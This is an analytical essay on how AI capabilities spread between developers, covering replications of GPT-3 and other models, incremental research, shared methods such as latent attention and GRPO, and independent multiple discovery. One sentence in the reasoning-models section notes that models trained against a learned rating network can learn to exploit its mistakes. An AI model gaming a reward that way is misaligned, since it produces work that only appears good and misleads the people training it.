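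Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a large language model. It records what went wrong and what they did about it. In their paper on the model, Zhang and colleagues note that earlier papers generally omit such details, probably because testing each emergency fix separately would cost far too much. Readers of the logbook can learn what Meta tried, but often not which fixes were needed.

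### What GPT-3 cost the second time

Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities compares the resources behind the two models. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
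| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta's final training run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's run for GPT-3, mostly because of better chips. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100, while Meta used the newer A100, which is up to six times as efficient and by 2022 cost about the same to rent. Free software for large training runs, such as Megatron, had also improved, so Meta had less code to write. Meta could also start from GPT-3's published hyperparameters.

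The totals are much less certain than the costs of the final runs. Cottier assumed that a project's total compute was about three times that of its final run, based on one expert's opinion and on intuition. Zhang and colleagues put their own total at roughly twice the final run, which would make it about $3.4 million, below Cottier's range.

Meta published OPT-175B 23 months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but most of the delay came before the project started, and building the model took less than three months. The gap therefore doesn't show how long a determined company would have needed. Waiting had also made the job cheaper. By the time OPT-175B appeared, copying GPT-3 closely was no longer the best way to match its performance. DeepMind had shown in March 2022 that smaller models trained on more text do better for the same compute, and Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion weights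 could match GPT-3 using about a third of the original compute.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion

EleutherAI set out in 2020 to replicate GPT-3 and release the result for free. Its members began with chips that Google lent to researchers, but they concluded that training a model of GPT-3's size on them would take more than two years, VentureBeat reported in early 2021. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing, then offered free use of its hardware in return for a model its customers could use. At that point the group hoped to finish by August.

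By the summer of 2021, EleutherAI's code could handle a model of 175 billion weights, but a worldwide shortage had delayed the chips it needed, according to the group's history of its first year (EleutherAI, 2021). It ended up training on 96 A100s, about a tenth as many as Meta used. Black and colleagues report that each chip performed 117 trillion operations per second. At that rate, training GPT-3 on the group's 96 chips would have taken nearly eleven months without interruption. A model of 20 billion weights was feasible, and the group finished one in January 2022.

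GPT-NeoX-20B was clearly weaker than GPT-3. EleutherAI (2022) reported that it averaged 49.3% on seven language tests, compared with 54.0% for Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model in OpenAI's API. On a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, it scored 29.0% and Davinci scored 33.4%. Guessing would give about 25%, so Davinci beat chance by about twice as much. EleutherAI had the published settings, working code and advice from people at the leading laboratories, but it would have needed ten times as many chips to match GPT-3.

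### How long other rebuilds took

GPT-2 was small enough for individuals to rebuild. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, posted their version in August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced the original. They used about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. OpenAI hadn't released the web pages it trained GPT-2 on, but it had explained how it chose them, so Gokaslan and Cohen collected a similar set.

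AlphaGo Zero was harder to replicate, though DeepMind had described the method thoroughly in October 2017. The program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and producing enough games took a huge amount of compute. ELF OpenGo, a rebuild by Facebook (now Meta), reached superhuman strength after two weeks on 2,000 graphics chips, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). The volunteers behind another rebuild, Leela Zero, had no such resources. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on AI and games, they published the program without trained weights, and people around the world donated time on their own machines to compute them. KataGo, a later program with an altered method, learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo.

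Facebook released an early version of ELF OpenGo, its replication of AlphaGo Zero, in May 2018, seven months after DeepMind's paper. That version had already beaten top professionals, but Facebook's conference paper didn't appear until May 2019, so the delay was either seven or 19 months, depending on which date one uses.

Attempts to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, show that it can be unclear what counts as a replication. DeepMind revealed its results at a competition in late 2020, with only a broad outline of the method. A university team that didn't know the exact design used these hints to design its own program, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months, training it for four weeks on 64 chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats this as a near-reproduction and puts RoseTTAFold's average accuracy score at 80.3, compared with AlphaFold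 2's 90.2, based on figures read off a published chart. EleutherAI's volunteers started their own rebuild in January 2021 and were still working on it that summer. Another academic project, OpenFold, retrained AlphaFold 2's actual design and matched its accuracy. It released its weights in June 2022, 11 months after DeepMind published the full method.

DeepSeek-R1's weights were already public, so people who rebuilt it wanted to learn how to train it. Within days of its release, the company Hugging Face began an open project to recreate the training data and code that DeepSeek had not published. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied DeepSeek's published reinforcement learning method to a Qwen model of 32 billion weights. DeepSeek had reported that the same model scored 47 on a mathematics competition after this training, but the researchers' first attempt scored only 30.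 They made several improvements that raised the score to 50, and published their code and data in March 2025. These projects all started from other developers' weights, and none retrained R1's 671 billion weights from scratch.

### Handing the work to AI agents

Much of replication is programming and debugging, which AI agents can now do. OpenAI tested this in April 2025 with PaperBench, a set of 20 machine learning papers. For each paper, an agent had to write the code from scratch, without seeing the original code, and run the experiments. Each paper's authors helped divide its replication into small parts, 8,316 across all the papers, which a language model graded. The best agent, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1.

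AI has improved so much since then that those scores are only a historical baseline. An easier benchmark, CORE-Bench, shows how quickly agents improved at one part of replication. Each agent receives a paper's code and data and must get the code running and reproduce the published results. The best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks in 2024. In December 2025, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95% after Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, corrected grading errors by hand, and he declared the benchmark solved. Running someone else's code is much simpler than reconstructing it from a paper, but human replicators often got stuck at that step too.

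Agents reduce the cost of labour more than the cost of chips. Cottier estimated that salaries for an average project like GPT-3 came to $1.7 million and compute to about 16 times as much, so even free engineers would have lowered the bill by only about 6%. But good engineers also waste less compute. Cottier thought that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with a compute budget of about $2 million, whereas about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it with $10 million. An agent with the skills of a leading laboratory's engineers might therefore save a small team several million dollars. It couldn't save the whole difference, because the large laboratories' advantage came partly from owning their chips rather than renting them.

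Replicators also have to pay for experiments, whoever designs them. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far less compute than the American leaders, spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs. They could have skipped most of those experiments if reading about other companies' methods were enough. Replication also takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a company that knew immediately how to copy a new model would need to train it, perhaps for three months, while the leader moved on.

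### Attempts that nobody announces

Failed replications seldom become public. The group that built a useless copy of a laser published nothing about it, and Collins learned of it only because he was interviewing people in the field. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, told Cottier about two failed attempts to replicate GPT-3 that Cottier had not come across. A survey of published replications will therefore make replication look easier than it is.

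Private successes, by contrast, make replication look slower. A company that rebuilds a rival's model for its own use has little reason to announce it, and may wait a long time if it does. DeepMind finished training Gopher, which was better than GPT-3, in December 2020, but outsiders learned about it a year later. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement of o1 in September 2024. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so the delay measured by public dates is five months.

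## Incremental research

A developer that can rebuild a rival's model usually does incremental research instead, making a relatively small change to an existing method.

Replicators also make changes, so incremental research differs from replication mainly in what the developer was aiming for. OPT-175B had a different activation function from GPT-3, but Cottier counted it as a replica because Meta had set out to match GPT-3. It is also hard to say when a change is large enough to make the result a new discovery. Cottier had no rule for this and judged case by case how directly an earlier result had influenced a later one.

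Someone who develops a variant of a model never obtains the original, so it isn't obvious that anything has spread. Cottier included incremental research in the study partly because a company that can build something better than GPT-3 could probably have built GPT-3, and partly because replications had become so expensive that there were few to examine.

### The nine variants of GPT-3

Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models that came out after GPT-3 and before OPT-175B, and classed them all as incremental research. Only some of them are among the nine models in the case studies. None of their developers widely released the weights. Four of the models show what developers changed.

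| Model | Developer | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Gopher and PaLM differ from GPT-3 mainly in being larger. Jurassic-1-Jumbo is almost the same size as GPT-3 but has a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Its vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, five times GPT-3's, includes whole phrases, so the model processes a text in fewer steps. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with roughly as much compute as Gopher to test its finding that smaller models trained on more text do better.

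Cottier guessed at several motives for varying a model. A developer may want higher scores, or a model for another language, as Naver did with its Korean HyperClova. Researchers also need something new to report, because journals and conferences have little interest in a model that matches an old result.

After Meta released OPT-175B, open publication reached more people than incremental research had. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people (90% confidence interval 200 to 3,000) were eligible to download the model. The core teams behind the other models totaled 73 people, not counting teams whose size Cottier couldn't estimate.

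### The diffusion cascade

Models like GPT-3 spread largely through what Cottier called a diffusion cascade, as one developer after another published the parts needed to build them.

The cascade began before GPT-3 existed. By November 2019 OpenAI had released the full GPT-2, whose design is close to GPT-3's, so anyone could inspect a smaller working model of similar design. In September 2019 Nvidia had released Megatron-LM, the software it used to train an 8-billion-weight model closely modelled on GPT-2. Megatron-LM splits each layer's calculations among several chips, because a large model doesn't fit on one.

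OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the model's settings but didn't explain the training software. In a 2021 paper, Nvidia and its collaborators explained how such software could train a model across thousands of chips. They combined Megatron-LM's method with two others: placing different layers on different chips, and having several copies of the model process different text. EleutherAI had also published its dataset, The Pile. Meta drew on all of this work for OPT-175B, whose weights other researchers could then download.

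Cottier rated, from 1 to 5, how much each kind of artifact had sped up the spread of such models. Training software got a 5, the build-up of details from many papers a 4, and smaller models and datasets a 3 each. These are personal judgements, but the use of one training package, Megatron-LM, is well documented. AI21 Labs, Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on its code. Sid Black, one of the main contributors to GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that Megatron-LM was frustrating to extend but "really fast".

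Developers who benefit from a cascade still have to get chips. PanGu-α, a Chinese model from 2021, had 200 billion weights, more than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on too little text and it fell well short of GPT-3's performance. Cottier couldn't tell whether they had run out of money or time, or hit a technical fault. BigScience, like EleutherAI, relied on sponsors for its compute, including €3 million worth from French research agencies.

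To stop a cascade, a developer would have to guard its software, data and training methods as well as its weights, and its competitors would have to do the same.

### DeepSeek's methods in other models

Researchers have developed many variants of the methods DeepSeek has published. One such method, *multi-head latent attention*, reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which use information from earlier tokens. A head computes a *query* for the current token and a *key* and a *value* for each earlier one. Comparing the query with all the keys determines how much of each value the head uses. The model stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them, and this store, the *KV cache*, grows with every token.

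Earlier designs saved memory by making heads share keys and values, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that these designs didn't perform as well as those that give each head its own. DeepSeek instead compresses a token's keys and values into one short list of numbers, stores only that list, and uses it to reconstruct each head's keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, each with 128 numbers for a key and 128 for a value, so an ordinary cache would hold 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 576 in the compressed list.

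Zhipu AI adopted latent attention for its model GLM-5. According to the company's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), the 576-number version did worse than an older shared-key design when Zhipu trained with Muon, an algorithm for updating the weights. Zhipu closed the gap by changing Muon so that different heads could update at different scales. It also cut the number of heads by a third and made each one larger, because DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit Nvidia's H800 chip.

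DeepSeek also refined the mixture-of-experts design. A small *router* in each layer sends every token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Routers tend to overuse some experts. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, but this can make the model worse at predicting text. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a way to balance the load without relying on that penalty. The rest of the design, including latent attention, came from DeepSeek's previous model, V2.

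Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, combines latent attention with another line of research. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 93 layers in the published configuration, of which 24 use a form of latent attention and 69 use Moonshot's own *Kimi Delta Attention*. Those 69 layers have no growing cache. Each keeps a memory of fixed size, a table W that links keys to values, and updates it at every token:

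W_new = W_old D + β (v − W_old D k) kᵀ

Here k and v are the new token's key and value. The factor D makes old information fade, and W_old D k is the value that the faded memory already gives for this key. The layer writes only the difference between that value and v, scaled by β. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that Moonshot's change was small. In an earlier method, Gated DeltaNet, all of the memory fades at the same rate, while Kimi Delta Attention lets each part fade at its own rate. If all the rates are equal, the two methods are the same.

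The change spread further within months. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) tested both methods in models of 5 to 15 billion weights and adopted Moonshot's version because it raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

DeepSeek's training rule GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, has spread too. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores them. GRPO compares each score r with the others in its group:

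advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The older standard method needed a second network to estimate an answer's likely score. The ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers who tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results started with GRPO. One of their improvements was to skip questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, since every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing.

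### Borrowing between the United States and China

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying while prominent American developers build on Chinese open models. One example is Inkling, the first model from Thinking Machines Lab, the American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. The company trained Inkling from scratch (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). But its mixture-of-experts design borrows from DeepSeek-V3, according to Weijin Research's *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (2026), and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 generated some of its training data. Inkling is not a copy of either model, and Raschka found several less common details in its design, such as short convolutions in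 every block, which mix information from neighbouring tokens.

The American coding company Cursor borrowed more directly, building its model Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further. Cursor has acknowledged this, Fortune (2026) reports. VentureBeat described Composer 2 as "secretly" built on a Chinese model, so developers may not advertise that they built on another company's model, even when its weights are openly published.

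Chinese developers have borrowed at least as much. The transformer came from Google, and OpenAI showed that long reasoning worked. Researchers in the United States developed Muon and Gated DeltaNet. Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next, and Moonshot later refined it. Epoch AI doubts that this exchange helps developers with less compute much more than it helps their richer rivals, who can read the same papers and have more chips to test the ideas.

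### Many small steps or a few large ones

If progress consists of many small improvements, a latecomer has to gather them from many sources, but might learn a few large ones from a few papers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain.

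*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measured how much individual improvements contributed. It defined a new method's gain at a given amount of compute as the number of operations the old method uses divided by the number the new one needs to match its performance. Most of the changes tested in a small transformer gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them, along with the gain from the transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the network design that transformers replaced, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

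The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as models got larger. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023 models, and estimated that switching to transformers would cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better balance of weights and text would cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all the smaller changes together by 2.6. The combined gain is roughly 3,360-fold by their estimate. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compared their sizes on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of the total.

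A small change to a method can evidently bring a large gain. Chinchilla, also one of Cottier's nine variants, changed little except the balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text, yet on this estimate it saved more compute than all the smaller changes put together.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the evidence that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs as conclusive. This is too strong, because the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations and their results were extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. The experiments also didn't test better training data, which may matter more than either design or training method.

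In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. Together they improved it about 15-fold, less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains. They warn that small models may benefit more from carefully chosen text than large ones do. They also think the main value of many design changes was to make very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't measure.

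Some gains stay within one company. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models by their score on a broad knowledge test, compute, release date and developer. Progress shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. Some developers were also much more efficient than others. Compared with small developers, Microsoft got 60.5 times as much from its compute and DeepSeek 2.3 times. This gap is a poor measure of inventiveness, because Microsoft was known for small models trained on synthetic text, which can score well for their size, and because a method DeepSeek has published counts as shared progress when other companies adopt it. For the highest-scoring models, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance.

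If the largest gains appear only in large training runs, a developer with few chips may get little from a paper that greatly helps a richer rival. It may not even be able to tell that the paper's method is good, because the advantage is barely visible in small tests.

### When everything is incremental

All nine of Cottier's models before OPT-175B were incremental research, and it is hard to think of a language model that wouldn't be. GPT-3 is largely GPT-2 with more than a hundred times as many weights. PaLM could be called a variant of GPT-3, of Gopher or of the original transformer. If nearly all research is incremental, the label doesn't show where a developer got its know-how or what would have stopped it. It is still useful evidence that a developer has the skill and the chips to build such a model.

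A narrower test would require naming a specific earlier artifact, showing that the developer had it, and asking whether the developer could have done the work without it. GLM-5 meets the first two conditions, because Zhipu credits DeepSeek with latent attention in its report and explains what it changed. Meta's Llama 4 is less clear. It uses a mixture of experts (*LIMINAL*, 2025) and came out just over three months after DeepSeek-V3, but Meta could have started from mixture-of-experts designs that Google researchers had published years earlier. Gopher is also doubtful, because DeepMind was already working on its predecessors when GPT-3 appeared.

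The third condition is too strict if taken literally. Cursor needed Kimi's weights to make Composer 2 as it is, but it could have made a similar product from Qwen or DeepSeek. A better test is how much worse or later the result would have been with the next best alternative. AliceAI's developers measured this when they compared Kimi Delta Attention with Gated DeltaNet. Few developers publish such comparisons, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose so little about their best models that outsiders can seldom name what these companies borrowed.

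## Independent multiple discovery

Researchers who have never been in touch often reach the same result at about the same time. Sociologists call such cases *multiples* and were studying them long before language models existed. A developer whose model resembles a rival's may therefore have borrowed nothing from it.

### Merton and the theory of multiples

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at around the same time. The list includes calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both invented, and natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both proposed. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

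The American sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper, "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery". He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery with only one known author is usually one that somebody else would have made if the first person hadn't published. The case of Henry Cavendish fits this view, because he left many of his results unpublished when he died in 1810 and other scientists later made the same discoveries. As the historian John Hedley Brooke explains, Merton also took scientists' concern for priority as a sign that others were close behind them.

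Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries. In about a fifth, the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were spread over ten years or more. So even an inevitable discovery can come a decade later without its first discoverer, and a decade is a very long time in AI.

Merton qualified the idea that discoveries are inevitable in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). Historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can tell how many capable people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within, say, five years. If funders try to avoid duplication by backing a single group, a discovery that seemed certain may not happen for years. Merton also thought great scientists mattered, because a genius does the work of many less gifted scientists,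 who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them.

A second discovery can also be useful when people have overlooked the first. One example is backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to correct each weight in a neural network. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method in 1970, but most AI researchers took it up only after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described it in 1986.

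### Whether two discoveries are the same

Critics of the lists object that many of the paired discoveries differed from each other. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied twelve people credited with discovering all or part of the conservation of energy in the 19th century. He found that they had rarely said the same thing, and that the resemblance between their ideas became clear only once physicists had the finished theory.

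The number of multiple discoveries one counts depends on how broadly one describes each discovery. For example, many developers independently had the idea of a bigger language model, but far fewer would have come up with GPT-3's particular mix of dense and sparse layers.

Chance alone also produces multiples. Suppose that each possible discovery attracts one successful attempt on average, and that the attempts are spread at random. The Poisson formula gives the probability that exactly k people make a given discovery, when the average is μ:

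P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

With μ = 1, 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one and 26% have two or more. The psychologist Dean Simonton found that the historical lists fit this formula fairly well. Kelly (2010) takes Simonton's result as a sign that inventors are interchangeable, but it is a poor argument for inevitability, because under this formula multiples can be common even when more than a third of possible discoveries are never made.

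In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) looked for multiples in a much larger collection of more than 40 million journal articles. They searched for papers that had independently displaced the same older paper, meaning that later authors cited the newer work instead. They found that some discoveries had far more co-discoverers than the Poisson formula predicts, and they regard this as support for Merton's main argument. But two papers can displace the same older one for different reasons, such as when one offers a faster method and the other a more accurate one.

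The management researcher Michaël Bikard looks for "idea twins", pairs of papers that later authors routinely cite in the same brackets. This method relies on specialists to judge whether two papers report the same discovery, which is better than inferring it from what the papers replaced. But it finds only pairs in which both groups published.

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein got around this problem in structural biology. When researchers work out a protein's shape, they deposit it in a shared archive, which keeps it confidential until release. If two teams deposit structures of the same protein before either is public, each must have solved it without seeing the other's. Hill and Stein found that the teams that lost these races were only 2.5% less likely to publish, though they were 18% less likely to appear in a top journal and received 20% fewer citations. AI companies have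 no such archive. A company that loses a race can drop the project or use the result privately, and outsiders will then count only one discoverer.

### Degrees of independence

Even researchers who never speak to each other read many of the same papers and hear the same news, so independence is a matter of degree and depends on what the later discoverer knew.

| What the later discoverer knew | Example | When it would probably have made the discovery without its rival |
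|---|---|---|
| Nothing of the rival's work, with no contact between them | Scientists who rediscovered Cavendish's unpublished results | At the same time |
| The same earlier publications as the rival | Darwin and Wallace, who had both read Malthus on population | At the same time, as long as those publications existed |
| That a rival had succeeded | Developers that turned to reasoning models after OpenAI announced o1 | Later, if the news prompted the work |
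| How the rival had succeeded | Zhipu, which read DeepSeek's account of latent attention | Impossible to tell from the result |

A developer that knows how its rival succeeded is doing replication or incremental research, even if it writes all its own code. If it knows only that the rival succeeded, it may still have to find the method itself, but its decision to fund the search wasn't independent.

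A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to classify a real case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and there was a million-dollar prize for settling whether their solutions can break down. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had proved that they can. The Next Web reported that the model ran as roughly 10,000 agents for about 88 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company started on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the seven problems that carry this prize.

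Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster posted that they had found a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI before they could publish.

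If OpenAI's account is complete, its researchers knew only that problems of this difficulty had become solvable, but if Buckmaster is right, they also knew something about how. The resemblance between the methods doesn't show which account is right, because both sides could have started from the same earlier work. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's model used an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed.

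### What a publication changes

Multiple discovery isn't diffusion, but how much time a publication saves others depends on how soon they would have made the same discovery, and so on how many groups are working on it. Suppose that a group working alone would take 24 months on average to find some training method, and that its chance of success is the same every month. With four such groups working separately, the first success comes after six months on average. If that group publishes, everyone has the method. If it keeps the method secret, each of the others still faces an average wait of another 24 months. Secrecy can therefore slow a particular rival considerably even when someone else is sure to find the method soon, which people who call secrecy futile tend to overlook.

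### How early GPT-3 came

Cottier made the only detailed attempt to estimate such a delay for language models. Cottier first combined three guesses about when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3 to appear, based on what they knew just before OpenAI announced it in May 2020.

Cottier based the first guess on the growth in training compute, extending five trend lines to see when each would reach the 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 and weighting them by how relevant they seemed.

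| Trend line | Months after May 2020 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep learning era | 17 | 40% | 6.8 |
| Language models, recent era of large models | 9 | 20% | 1.8 |
| All AI models, whole deep learning era | 33 | 20% | 6.6 |
| Unusually large models only | 22 | 10% | 2.2 |
| All AI models, recent era of large models | 75 | 10% | 7.5 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **24.9** |

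On this evidence, GPT-3 came about 25 months early. Nearly a third of that average comes from the 75-month trend. Cottier considered this trend noisy and left it out when calculating the margin of error, but kept it in the average. Without it, the average would be about 19 months.

These lines describe typical models, and GPT-3 was always going to be an outlier. Cottier therefore also asked when a model ten times above the language trend would have reached GPT-3's size. Models that far above the trend were fairly common; Google's chatbot Meena, from January 2020, had used about 11 times as much compute as the trend predicted. The answer was July 2020, only two months after the real date, but it depends heavily on the choice of ten. Language models' compute was growing by a factor of 10^0.8 a year, so moving the line by a factor of ten moves the date by 1/0.8 years, or 15 months, which is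 the whole difference between this guess and the 17 months in the table's first row. In 2016 Google's translation system had been more than 300 times above the trend, and by that standard GPT-3 was not early.

The third guess, 12 months, came from one researcher who had trained large language models. The researcher told Cottier that GPT-3 probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early, but that it was hard to know.

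Cottier gave the three guesses weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

The 90% interval of 5 to 17 months is too narrow. Cottier allowed ten months either way on each of the three guesses, and averaging them reduces that to about six only if their errors are unrelated. But two of the guesses use the same data and trend line, as Cottier acknowledged. The ten months was also a standard deviation, which usually covers about two thirds of cases, not 90%. The estimate supports the view that GPT-3 was early, but it hardly supports a figure as precise as 11 months.

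### How long the next developer would have taken

A model can surprise experts even when a rival is about to finish a similar one. Cottier therefore also estimated how long it would have taken anyone else to discover a model with GPT-3's abilities, or the scaling laws behind it, if OpenAI had published neither. The estimate was six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

Cottier reached the six-month estimate by lowering the 11 months by judgement. This was partly because Turc, the former Google engineer, had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising, and partly because leading developers had been getting more interested in large language models since 2018, when OpenAI released the first GPT and Google released BERT. Cottier knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning, and so widened the interval. Cottier also used six months as the estimate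 of how much GPT-3 had sped up those two companies. The wait for the next discoverer could be shorter than that, because some other company might have got there before either of them.

There is some evidence that others were close. DeepMind's researchers began scaling up language models soon after Irving joined in October 2019, he told Cottier, because they wanted to use them in AI alignment research. OpenAI's staff worried that a competitor would publish first, and one senior employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that this had made delaying the GPT-3 paper tense. Merton had noticed the same fear among scientists and blamed it for many premature papers.

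The four months between OpenAI's scaling laws and GPT-3 were probably too short for a rival to prepare, train and publish a similar model. Cottier thought a well-equipped rival would have had just enough time, but Meta needed four months just to get from a trained OPT-175B to a paper. A rival that built its model from OpenAI's formulas would also still have depended on OpenAI.

Irving's remark about GPT-3's "organizational push" suggests that DeepMind would have moved more slowly without it. Irving didn't make clear whether the push came from the paper, the later publicity or inside knowledge. Developers at two or more leading laboratories told Cottier that information sometimes leaks between laboratories, so some rivals may have known about GPT-3 before the paper came out.

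The other main argument against a near-multiple is that nobody announced a comparable model for a year. Cottier thought it less than 50% likely that a rival had one and held it back to add something new, because the extra work should have taken under six months and nothing appeared in that time. This argument is weak, because DeepMind said nothing about Gopher for a year. Gopher may well have owed its size to GPT-3, but outsiders would have seen the same silence from an equally secretive project that owed nothing to GPT-3.

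Six months is a reasonable guess, but the range of 1 to 18 months is more informative. By publishing when it did, OpenAI may have saved its rivals as much as a year and a half, or it may have been so close to being overtaken that it could hardly have waited. Cottier suspected that OpenAI could have published later and still been first, but did not have enough evidence to be confident.

### Reasoning models

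OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Ten weeks later the research institute Ai2 released Tülu 3, a family of open models, and described a training step it called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A program checks each answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem, and rewards the model only if the answer is right. The usual alternative was a second network that predicted human ratings, but models can learn to exploit its mistakes.

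DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model the day before Tülu 3 appeared. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, the same day Moonshot introduced Kimi k1.5. Both companies had trained their models to reason at length, mainly by rewarding correct final answers.

Kuhn's objection applies to Tülu 3. Ai2 used verifiable rewards to gain a few points on tests of mathematics and instruction-following, but the resulting models did not reason at length as o1 did. Ai2 presented the technique as a simpler form of existing methods such as STaR (2022), in which a model learns from its own explanations when they lead to right answers. Outsiders cannot judge whether Ai2 and OpenAI found the same thing, because OpenAI never published its method.

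DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 are a better example of independent discovery. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on searching through a tree of possible next steps, or on a second model that graded each step. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported that neither had worked well. Moonshot reported good results without either. The two papers came out at almost the same time, so neither company could have learned this from the other's paper, and each most likely worked it out through its own experiments.

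Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Earlier work also points to independent discovery. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the training rule it used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1. After Kimi k1.5 came out, the Moonshot researcher Flood Sung recalled that a co-founder had seen long chains of reasoning work in small arithmetic experiments more than a year earlier, but that the company had prioritized other work until o1 appeared.

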